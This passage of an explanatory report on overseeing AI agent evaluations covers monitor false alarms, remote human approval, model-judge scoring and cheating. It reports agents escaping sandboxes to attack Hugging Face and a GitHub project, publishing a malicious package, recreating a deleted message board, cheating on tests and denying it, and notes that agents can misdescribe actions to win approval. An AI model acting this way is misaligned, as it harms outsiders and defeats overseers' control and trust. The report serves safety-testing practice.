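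| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 4.5 | 31% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one alert in 220 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer will spend about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find four or five real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, checking every alert takes about two and a half hours.

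If *b* is the share of runs that are out of scope, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is very small, raising *c* from 90% to 100% increases this share only slightly, while reducing *f* increases it a lot.

These rates are per run. A monitor that judges every action has many more chances to make a mistake. If each run has 300 actions and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, about 3% of harmless runs (roughly 3,000 in the example) will produce at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

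The problem largely disappears when out-of-scope actions are common. In UK AISI's test, where they occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a monitor with the same 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about nine true alerts and one false one. Testers may not know beforehand how common these actions will be, because the rate varies so much between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures apply only once a model has reached that point, so they are much higher than the rate per run. Newer models are not necessarily safer. UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations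 more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Layered systems like OpenAI's reduce false alarms by applying slower checks only to the runs that a faster check has flagged. If the first layer flags 1% of harmless runs and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined false alarm rate is 0.01%. But layering also misses more real cases. If each layer catches 90% of them, the two together catch 81%. Both calculations assume that the layers make mistakes independently. If unusual but harmless runs tend to confuse both layers, the combined false alarm rate will be higher than 0.01%.

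OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity its first layer has cleared, to look for anything that layer missed. In the example above, where a monitor misses one real case in every 200,000 runs, a 5% sample would find a missed case about once in four million runs. The sample is more useful if misses are much more common than expected, because it can then reveal that the first layer is not working.

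### How much can happen before a run stops

The harm done before a run stops grows with the rate of action multiplied by the delay. An agent that takes two consequential actions a minute will take about 60 before a monitor stops it at half an hour, and a hundred such agents working in parallel will take about 6,000. The delay includes the wait for the next check, the time a person takes to respond to the alert, and the time needed to end the run. At UK AISI in July, almost all of the delay came before the alert.

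Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's figures for its own delays. In September, a model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox.

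The September case is better evidence than the replay, because the system detected the problem live. OpenAI built the expanded system after the Hugging Face incident, so its designers knew what they were looking for when they ran the replay. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's test. That claim is hypothetical, so it deserves less weight than a live detection.

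Whether half an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. It would have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face. In the Mythos 5 run that published a malicious package on PyPI, the package reached 15 systems in about an hour, so a check after 30 minutes could have come too late for some of them. When a single action can do lasting damage, such as publishing a package or sending a deceptive message to a stranger, the monitor has to pause the action before it happens, perhaps until a person approves it. Slower checks work better for actions that do harm only when they accumulate.

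A stop rule also has to specify how much to stop. UK AISI ended all related runs, which was sensible because agents in different runs had been using the same accounts, and ending only the run that set off the alarm would have left the others going. Scientific American describes a narrower response by OpenAI, whose agents had been sharing information on an improvised message board inside the company's systems. OpenAI deleted the board and revoked credentials, but the agents set up another board and resumed collaborating.

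Stopping a test for every violation would make testing impractical. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut inside a simulation, testers can deal with the spoiled measurement when they score the run. Contacting someone outside the test justifies stopping the agent at once because it creates a risk for that person.

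### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, so testers can mistake an outage for a harmless test. They can have the harness pause whenever the monitor fails to respond, or let the run continue without it. Pausing is safer for outsiders, but if the time limit keeps running, an outage will lower the model's score. Testers can check the monitor by deliberately trying a harmless action outside the permitted scope, such as contacting a website they own, and seeing whether an alert arrives. The agent should have no access to the monitor's rules or logs, as in Provos's design for IronCurtain.

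A reviewer model may also share the tested model's mistakes. If the agent mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, a similar model reading the same transcript may do the same. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may help, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers. A network alarm has different weaknesses because it does not reason about whether a target is simulated, so it is probably a better complement to a reviewer model than a second reviewer would be. In July, the general alarm detected what the testers had missed, even though it had no information about the test's purpose.

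When the monitor can end a run on its own, false alarms can also distort the results. If testers count a wrongly stopped run as a failure, they will underestimate what the model can do. The chance of a wrongful stop grows with the length of the run. With one false alarm in every 1,000 harmless actions, it is about 2% for a 20-action run and about 26% for a 300-action run. Harder tasks generally take more actions, so the monitor would reduce scores most on the tasks that best reveal a dangerous capability. A successful attack may also look more suspicious than a failed one, which would make the bias worse.

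Leaving out the stopped runs still skews the results, because the runs that remain are disproportionately short. It is better to pause a flagged run, check it and let it continue if the alarm was false. If the run cannot be resumed, testers can repeat it, and they should report how many runs the monitor stopped.

### What UK AISI changed before resuming

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation activity that week. UK AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

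In August, UK AISI said it would extend the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber tests, and require a justification for any internet access. Anthropic confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing. These controls could have prevented much of the harm in July, without needing to recognise deception, if they had let agents download tools but not upload code or contact people.

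UK AISI also introduced real-time monitoring. In August, it planned a monitor that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened. If it works as intended, the monitor would shorten the wait before the alarm, which lasted days and made up nearly all of the delay. How well it works depends on how precisely UK AISI defines each test's scope and how many false alarms the monitor raises.

UK AISI also said it would change how it designs evaluations, by adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. The checks remove one reason for agents to go out of scope, but they would not have prevented the whole incident, because agents also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In its October account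 of the alignment failures, UK AISI (2026) says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The institute itself provided this account of the changes. OpenAI's experience suggests why outside checks are useful. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with additional safeguards, and later that month the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. UK AISI said in August it intended to have METR review its own incident.

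## People who supervise from a distance

When a monitor cannot classify an action as inside or outside a test's scope, the harness can hold the action for a person to decide. ARC Evals' overseers followed one agent at a time, but a remote supervisor may now answer requests from many runs at once. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains how to answer these requests in Hawk, even from a phone.

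### What the supervisor sees and decides

Testers first write an approval policy that sets which actions wait for a person's decision. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes how these policies work in Inspect. Testers can select actions by tool, so that every command-line request waits while requests to read a file go ahead. They can also select by the details of a request. For example, if an agent operates a desktop computer, they might hold its mouse clicks and key presses and let everything else through. Testers can also have a program decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person, as IronCurtain does. Inspect rejects any action that the policy doesn't cover, so a gap in the policy restricts the agent and may lower its score.

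Once the run has started, the supervisor picks it from a list that shows which runs are waiting. Hawk replays the conversation so far, then shows the model's messages and actions as they happen, along with the number of tokens used. For each held action, the supervisor sees the tool and the exact request, with any code laid out over several lines. Some tools add context, such as the text around a proposed edit. The supervisor then approves the action, rejects it or ends the run. After a rejection, the model receives an explanation and can try something else. The supervisor cannot correct a command before approving it, although a program doing the same job can.

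Supervisors can also step in when no action is waiting. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, they can interrupt the model, cancel a single command, or send a message that the agent receives at the start of its next turn. They can also end the run, but then they must choose whether to score it or treat it as an error, and either choice can skew the results. A message can also affect the score if it acts as a hint.

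Hawk also has a graceful stop, which scores partial work, and a deletion command, which METR says tears down the run immediately. Deletion is the better choice when an agent is acting against outsiders, since the score no longer matters much.

### What the screen leaves out

When a test takes place entirely on computers, there is little to see in the room, but being close to the agent's tools can still help. One of ARC Evals' overseers could see that the browsing software was faulty and work around it. An approver who sees only a request to type into a page may blame the model instead.

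The supervisor also approves a script from its text, without seeing what it will find when it runs. Some agents carry out their own actions and send Inspect only the model's requests for review. For these agents, UK AISI cautions that a recorded approval shows only that an action was permitted, and the agent may never have carried it out. The log omits automatic approvals. Inspect also cannot hold requests that a model provider sends directly to outside tool servers, so it raises an error if testers combine these with an approval policy.

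A supervisor who follows one run may miss a pattern that spans several. In UK AISI's July test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used, and any one transcript would have shown only part of this. Hawk's list of waiting runs can also be incomplete. A large batch has several workers, each handling some of the runs. If Hawk cannot read one worker's waiting list, it displays a warning and lists that worker's runs as running, even if some are waiting for an answer.

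In physical experiments, a person on the spot can notice what the instruments miss. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes a reactor experiment at Vinca, Yugoslavia, in 1958. Two radiation detectors had reached their maximum reading, so they showed a steady level while the power kept rising. The researchers had disconnected a third detector because it was erratic. One of them then smelled ozone and realised what was happening. A remote operator would have seen two detectors that agreed. But all six people in the room received a large dose of radiation, and one of them died.

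Good instruments can reduce the need for people to be near a hazard. During a 1965 accident at the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union, staff in a building about 50 metres away monitored the radiation. Emergency workers later used the readings to decide when it was safe to enter, and went in for less than a minute at a time. None of them received more than 0.3 rem, whereas a dose of several hundred rem can kill.

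### How much work approval takes

Suppose testers do 1,000 runs of 200 actions each. A person who spends 20 seconds approving each action would need about 1,100 hours. If a monitor flags 1% of the actions and a person reviews only those, at a minute each, the review takes about 33 hours.

| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Time per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200,000 | 20 seconds | 1,111 hours |
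| Review the 1% flagged | 2,000 | 1 minute | 33 hours |
| Review the 5% flagged | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours |
| Review the 1% flagged, with more context | 2,000 | 10 minutes | 333 hours |

Suppose an ordinary approval takes time *a*, a flagged action takes time *r*, and the monitor flags a share *q* of actions. Selective review then takes *qr*/*a* times as long as approving everything, regardless of the number of runs. In the first comparison, this ratio is 3%. Selective review stops saving time when *q* reaches *a*/*r*, which here is a third of all actions.

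The assumption of one minute may be optimistic, because a supervisor judging the 150th action of a run may have to read much of what came before. The flagging rate depends mainly on the monitor's false alarms.

The total also doesn't show when the work arrives. If the 1,000 runs take place over a single weekend, the monitor will flag about 42 actions an hour, day and night. Reviewing them would keep one person busy for 42 minutes of every hour, so testers would need several people working in shifts. To approve every action, they would need about 23 people working at any moment.

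Approval also takes time away from the agent. In Hawk, the time an action spends waiting for approval counts toward the run's time limit. Two hundred approvals at 20 seconds each use up 67 minutes, even if the supervisor always answers at once. On a task with a two-hour limit, the agent would lose more than half its time and would probably score lower. Under selective review, an average run has two flagged actions and loses about two minutes.

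Under selective review, nobody looks at a dangerous action that the monitor misses. How much this weakness matters depends on how many dangerous actions people would have caught if every action had needed their approval.

### How well people review approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks users for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone does not prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

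To measure how carefully people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. In auto mode, software reviews the requests instead. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

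Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a trained supervisor watching for out-of-scope actions might do better. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a cyber test calls for attacks on the right target, which may make out-of-scope actions harder to spot. The decline over a session is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is based on comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

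People who receive too many requests also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about command-line requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Data from real use suggest the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model rather than a person graded the harm.

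The experiment suggests that having people review every action may achieve very little. Suppose the 200,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. People who review every action and refuse 5% of the dangerous ones will stop five, after 1,111 hours of work. If a monitor selects the actions for review, including 90 of the dangerous ones, and reviewers refuse half of those 90, they will stop 45 in 33 hours. Selective review stops more dangerous actions as long as reviewers refuse more than about 6% of the ones they see.

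Reviewers may still fall well short of half. Nearly all the flagged actions will be false alarms, and a supervisor who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a real alarm out of habit. Supervisors may also rely on the monitor so much that they stop looking at anything it has not flagged.

### Los Alamos before and after remote control

Nuclear researchers started moving people away from a hazardous test in the 1940s. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, were measuring how much material it takes to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. They put pieces together by hand until they had almost enough. In August 1945, a researcher let a heavy brick slip onto an assembly with a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core, and the resulting chain reaction gave him a fatal dose of radiation. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment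 with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold up one edge of a reflecting shell, when the shell slipped. He died nine days later. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that Los Alamos then ended all hands-on experiments of this kind and used remote-controlled machines instead.

The review by McLaughlin and colleagues lets us compare what happened before and after. The table lists accidents with metal assemblies at Los Alamos and gives their size as the number of fissions (atoms split).

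| Accident | Operation | Fissions (quadrillions) | Reported doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | By hand | 10 | 510 rem (fatal) and about 50 rem |
| May 1946 | By hand | 3 | About 2,100 rem (fatal); seven others, 37–360 rem |
| February 1951 | Remote | 100 | None |
| April 1952 | Remote | 15 | None |
| February 1954 | Remote | 56 | None |
| February 1957 | Remote | 120 | None significant |
| June 1960 | Remote | 60 | Too small to measure |

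The 1957 accident produced 40 times as many fissions as the one that killed Slotin. It damaged the machine beyond practical repair, but the operators were a quarter of a mile away and received no significant dose.

If other kinds of assembly are included, Los Alamos had four accidents between February 1945 and May 1946, which killed two people and exposed eleven others to radiation. It had eight more between 1949 and 1962, with no deaths. Remote control clearly made accidents less harmful to operators. It is harder to say whether it made them less common, because that depends on how many experiments took place. One machine alone, Lady Godiva, produced well over 1,000 controlled bursts. Researchers had also learned more about the materials by then, and the later machines could shut down a chain reaction automatically.

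Work still done by hand remained dangerous. At Sarov, in Russia, a machine could bring the two halves of an experiment together by remote control while the operators stayed behind about three metres of concrete, but researchers still stacked the parts by hand. In 1997, one of them dropped a copper shell onto the lower half and died within three days.

The comparison with AI tests holds only for people near a physical hazard. Distance and thick walls weaken radiation, but an agent with a network connection can reach a stranger's computer just as easily wherever its supervisor is. For outsiders, the equivalent of the quarter-mile gap is a sandbox with no outside connection.

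At Los Alamos, a chain reaction typically ended soon after it began, because the material expanded or the machine separated the pieces. Stopping an AI run, however, does not recall a message the agent has sent or remove a malicious package that other people have already installed. Another difference is that an agent writes the requests its supervisor reads, so it can win approval for a harmful action by describing it misleadingly.

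### How to make remote approval work better

Asking people for fewer approvals makes sense if they then give each one more attention. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But users may also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. An agent may also depart from an approved plan. It is probably best to require human approval for single actions that could do lasting harm and leave the rest to the monitor. Even with auto mode available, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

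Testers can measure their supervisors' performance by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. A supervisor who refuses all of 20 planted requests probably catches at least 86% of similar ones, which is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Adding 20 requests to the 2,000 flagged ones adds only 1% to the work. But real out-of-scope actions may be subtler than the planted ones, so the true figure could be lower. Planted requests might also keep supervisors alert by making danger seem more common, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

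Rotating supervisors would help if their attention falls during a session. At 20 seconds each, 50 requests take about 17 minutes, so supervisors would have to hand over several times an hour. Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit would be limited, because even early in their sessions, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Perfect rotation would therefore still have let about five out of six through.

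A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch about 25%. Matching auto mode's 89% would take about 15 such reviewers. In practice, people's mistakes overlap. Before the 1952 accident at Los Alamos, two people independently made the same error in a calculation. A graph of the earlier measurements would have shown the danger, but nobody had drawn it, although the rules required it. A second reviewer may therefore be more useful if they use a different method instead of repeating the first reviewer's work.

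Having a person review commands alongside software may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only six of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person might add more if they saw only the doubtful cases and had enough time and context to judge them.

Testers also need to decide what happens when nobody answers. By default, Hawk holds the action until somebody does, which prevents that action from harming outsiders but can use up the run's time limit. METR also lets testers set a deadline, after which Hawk rejects the action. The agent then carries on with the run and may try another approach, including one that needs no approval. In a high-risk test, it is safer to leave the run paused or end it. Testers can repeat the run if the delay has spoiled the score.

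The person on call also needs permission to act. In Hawk, only people with the necessary rights to all of a run's models and code can access its live controls, so someone who notices a problem may be unable to stop the run. Testers should arrange this access before the run starts. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that workers who handle nuclear material should have the power to stop work themselves.

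A safeguard that stops a process by default works only if people don't disable it. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, a safety timer stopped the pump that was filling a reactor unless someone pressed a button about every ten seconds. When a colleague asked the technician at the controls to bring him a tool, the technician wedged the button with a chip of wood. The reactor filled until it went critical. An automatic system shut it down, but three people received radiation doses above the quarterly limit.

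Someone could make the same mistake with remote approval. Hawk accepts answers from programs as well as people, and METR supplies a sample program that approves every request unless its user sets it to reject them all. If someone left this program connected during a test, it would answer requests promptly even though nobody was reading them. Planting a dangerous request would reveal the problem.

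## Scoring a test without a human observer

In ARC Evals' early tests, a person decided whether each run had succeeded. When there are thousands of runs, testers usually score them with a program that looks for a fixed answer or a second model that applies a written standard, and human experts check some of the results.

### Three scorers and their typical mistakes

A program that checks for a fixed answer uses very little input. In a capture-the-flag task it reads only the submitted flag, and in a coding task it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same submission.

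Many of a scoring program's mistakes start with the people who wrote the task. According to OpenAI, the reference answer may be wrong, the criteria may demand details that the task never mentioned, or a missing file may make the task impossible. In each case, a capable model can score zero. The program can also pass a model that got the right answer by a forbidden method, because it only checks the answer. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

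Fixed answers also limit what testers can ask. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that forecasts based on such tests overestimate what models can do in practice. His evidence comes from research inside AI companies. Cyberattacks are probably easier to score this way, since an attacker either gets into a system or does not, but a plan for a fraud or a weapon has no single correct answer.

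A model judge can score such a plan. It receives the written standard and either the answer or the whole transcript. With the transcript, it can also consider how the tested model reached its answer. Its verdict depends on how it interprets the standard and the task.

A human expert can read the same material and may know things the standard leaves out, such as whether a step that looks right on paper would fail in practice. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

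| Scorer | What it takes in | Typical false success | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checking a fixed answer | The submitted answer or code | A right answer reached by a forbidden shortcut | A correct answer that doesn't match a faulty reference |
| Model applying a written standard | The standard, and the answer or transcript | Partial work that the judge reads leniently | A valid answer to a task the judge misunderstood |
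| Human expert | The same material, plus the expert's own knowledge | A shortcut buried in a very long transcript | A valid method the expert doesn't recognise |

### How often model judges disagree with people

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) compared model judges with human annotators across nine languages. Government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada gave two agents with simulated tools 156 tasks in each language, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Human annotators and two model judges then decided whether each agent had behaved safely, for instance by refusing to find a fake passport.

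The larger judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent started a malicious task, then paused to ask a question. The annotators failed it for complying in part, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. One judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

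Making every score a little stricter would not fix this, because the disagreement between the judges and people varied by language. In Mandarin Chinese, for example, both judges were already stricter than people. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These figures are not quite error rates, because the human annotators also disagreed about some transcripts. In doubtful cases, some annotators chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the transcript as impossible to assess, which removed it from the comparison. The original written standard was also at fault, because it described only ways to fail. The testers later rewrote it to define passes as well.

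The exercise is also limited as a guide to capability tests because whether an agent behaved safely is more open to interpretation than whether it found a flag. Its judges are also old, since UK AISI announced the exercise in July 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but testers still need to check the particular judge they use.

An unreliable judge can also make it hard to explain a surprising result. South Korea's institute ran a variation with models of different sizes and found that larger models were usually safer. But one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version, and the testers could not tell whether the model had behaved worse or the judge had mislabelled its runs.

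Testers can check a judge by having people score a sample of the runs without knowing the judge's verdicts. Seah and colleagues kept the verdicts off the annotators' main sheet for this reason, after feedback from an earlier exercise.

### Identical conditions and more runs

Automation lets testers give every model the same prompt, tools and limits. A human overseer's behaviour is harder to standardise. In ARC Evals' TaskRabbit test, for example, the researcher gave the model a hint when it got stuck.

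Identical settings may still suit some models better than others. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, testers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model's success rate fell at higher temperatures while the other's hardly changed, so comparing them only at a high temperature would have put the first model at a disadvantage.

Automation also makes it practical to do many more runs, which reduces the effect of luck. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and testers do *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, 10 runs give a standard error of 14.5 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval of 2–58%. With 100 runs, the standard error falls by a factor of only about 3.2, to 4.6 points, and the interval narrows to 21–39%.

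This formula fails when every run has the same result, because it gives a standard error of zero. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved UK AISI's newest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also solve all 12 about one time in 20. A median run took about 15 hours, so a person would have needed roughly 180 hours to watch them all.

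Repeating the same tasks also reduces the standard error less than the formula suggests. Suppose a model's success probability has variance *b* across tasks, and its results on repeated attempts at the same task have average variance *w*. With *m* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error is √(*b*/*m* + *w*/(*mk*)), and more attempts at each task reduce only the second term.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error |
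|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 3.8 points |

The table assumes an average success rate of 30%, with *b* = 0.09 and *w* = 0.12. Doubling the attempts from five to ten barely reduces the error, but using the extra 200 runs on new tasks reduces it considerably. Seah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their cyber tests, where the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. New tasks take more work, though, because someone has to write them and check that they work.

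### Larger compute budgets

Testers can also run each test for much longer when no human has to watch it. UK AISI's network attack tests had already shown that a larger token budget raises scores. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect on shorter cyber tasks and found that about 8% of them were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

Token budgets have an even larger effect on estimates of how long a task a model can handle. UK AISI calculates an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A report that gave only the lower figure could greatly understate what a model can do.

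A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most informative about danger. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

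A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have done better with a larger budget. In the joint exercise, one of the two models reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set of cyber tasks, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference because the model was using its tokens unproductively. UK AISI also found that extra tokens did not help on a set of healthcare questions, where models cannot easily check their own work. It recommends reporting scores at several token budgets so that readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

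### How scoring errors distort rare results

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it records as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it records as failures. If the true success rate is *t*, the observed rate is sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

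If a scorer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an observed success rate of 30% means a true rate of about 29%, because the errors nearly cancel out. But an observed rate of 6% means a true rate of only about 1.2%. In that case, the scorer would mark about 60 of 1,000 runs as successes, and about 49 of those would be failures.

For rare results, a small mistake about the specificity also matters a great deal:

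| Specificity | True rate if 6% observed | True rate if 30% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| 96% | 2.3% | 30.2% |

When a dangerous capability first appears, a model often succeeds only rarely, so a tester may have to decide whether it can do something 2% of the time or not at all. If an automated scorer correctly marks 94–96% of failed runs as failures (its specificity), an observed success rate of 6% is compatible with either. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would require people to check about 1,800 failed runs.

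It is usually easier to have experts check the recorded successes. In the example, they would read 60 transcripts instead of 1,000 and could remove the false successes. The scorer would have missed only about one real success in the other 940 runs. This works less well for a scorer with low sensitivity, because most of the real successes would be among the runs nobody reads.

A judge as unreliable as some of those in the joint exercise could not measure a rare capability. If it mistook a quarter of failures for successes, it would report a 25% success rate for a model that never succeeded.

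### Cheating in tests

The formula assumes that testers know how often the scorer mistakes a failure for a success. That rate can change when a new model finds ways to get a passing score without doing the task. A scorer with 99% specificity on an older model might do much worse on a new model that looks for shortcuts.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models attempted to cheat in cyber tests. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or rule-breaking shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Common forms included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. UK AISI used a language-model monitor to search the transcripts for cheating and checked the monitor against examples identified by hand.

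All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from UK AISI's charts and reports how often the models' written reasoning revealed the cheating.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
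| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They count attempts, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised the scores. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. More capable models did not cheat more often, which UK AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

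Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was not much better as evidence. Opus 4.7 gave no written reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases. A human observer would have had the same gaps, although either a human or an automated scorer could still examine the model's actions.

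How evaluators count cheating can have a very large effect on a result. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same harness. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

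| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with abilities it never demonstrated. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

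METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may well be right, but the test contributed little to it.

Human review helps when a shortcut leaves visible traces. OpenAI describes METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the automated scores implied a horizon (the length of task the model could handle) of about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when they stopped counting those successes.

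### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company to try to get a passing score on a test. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a flag. The agents ran with reduced safeguards in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some were impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up on them. Some agents began looking for ways to cheat, found one another through an improvised message board, and shared information about the test and ways around its limits. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed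 on the board.

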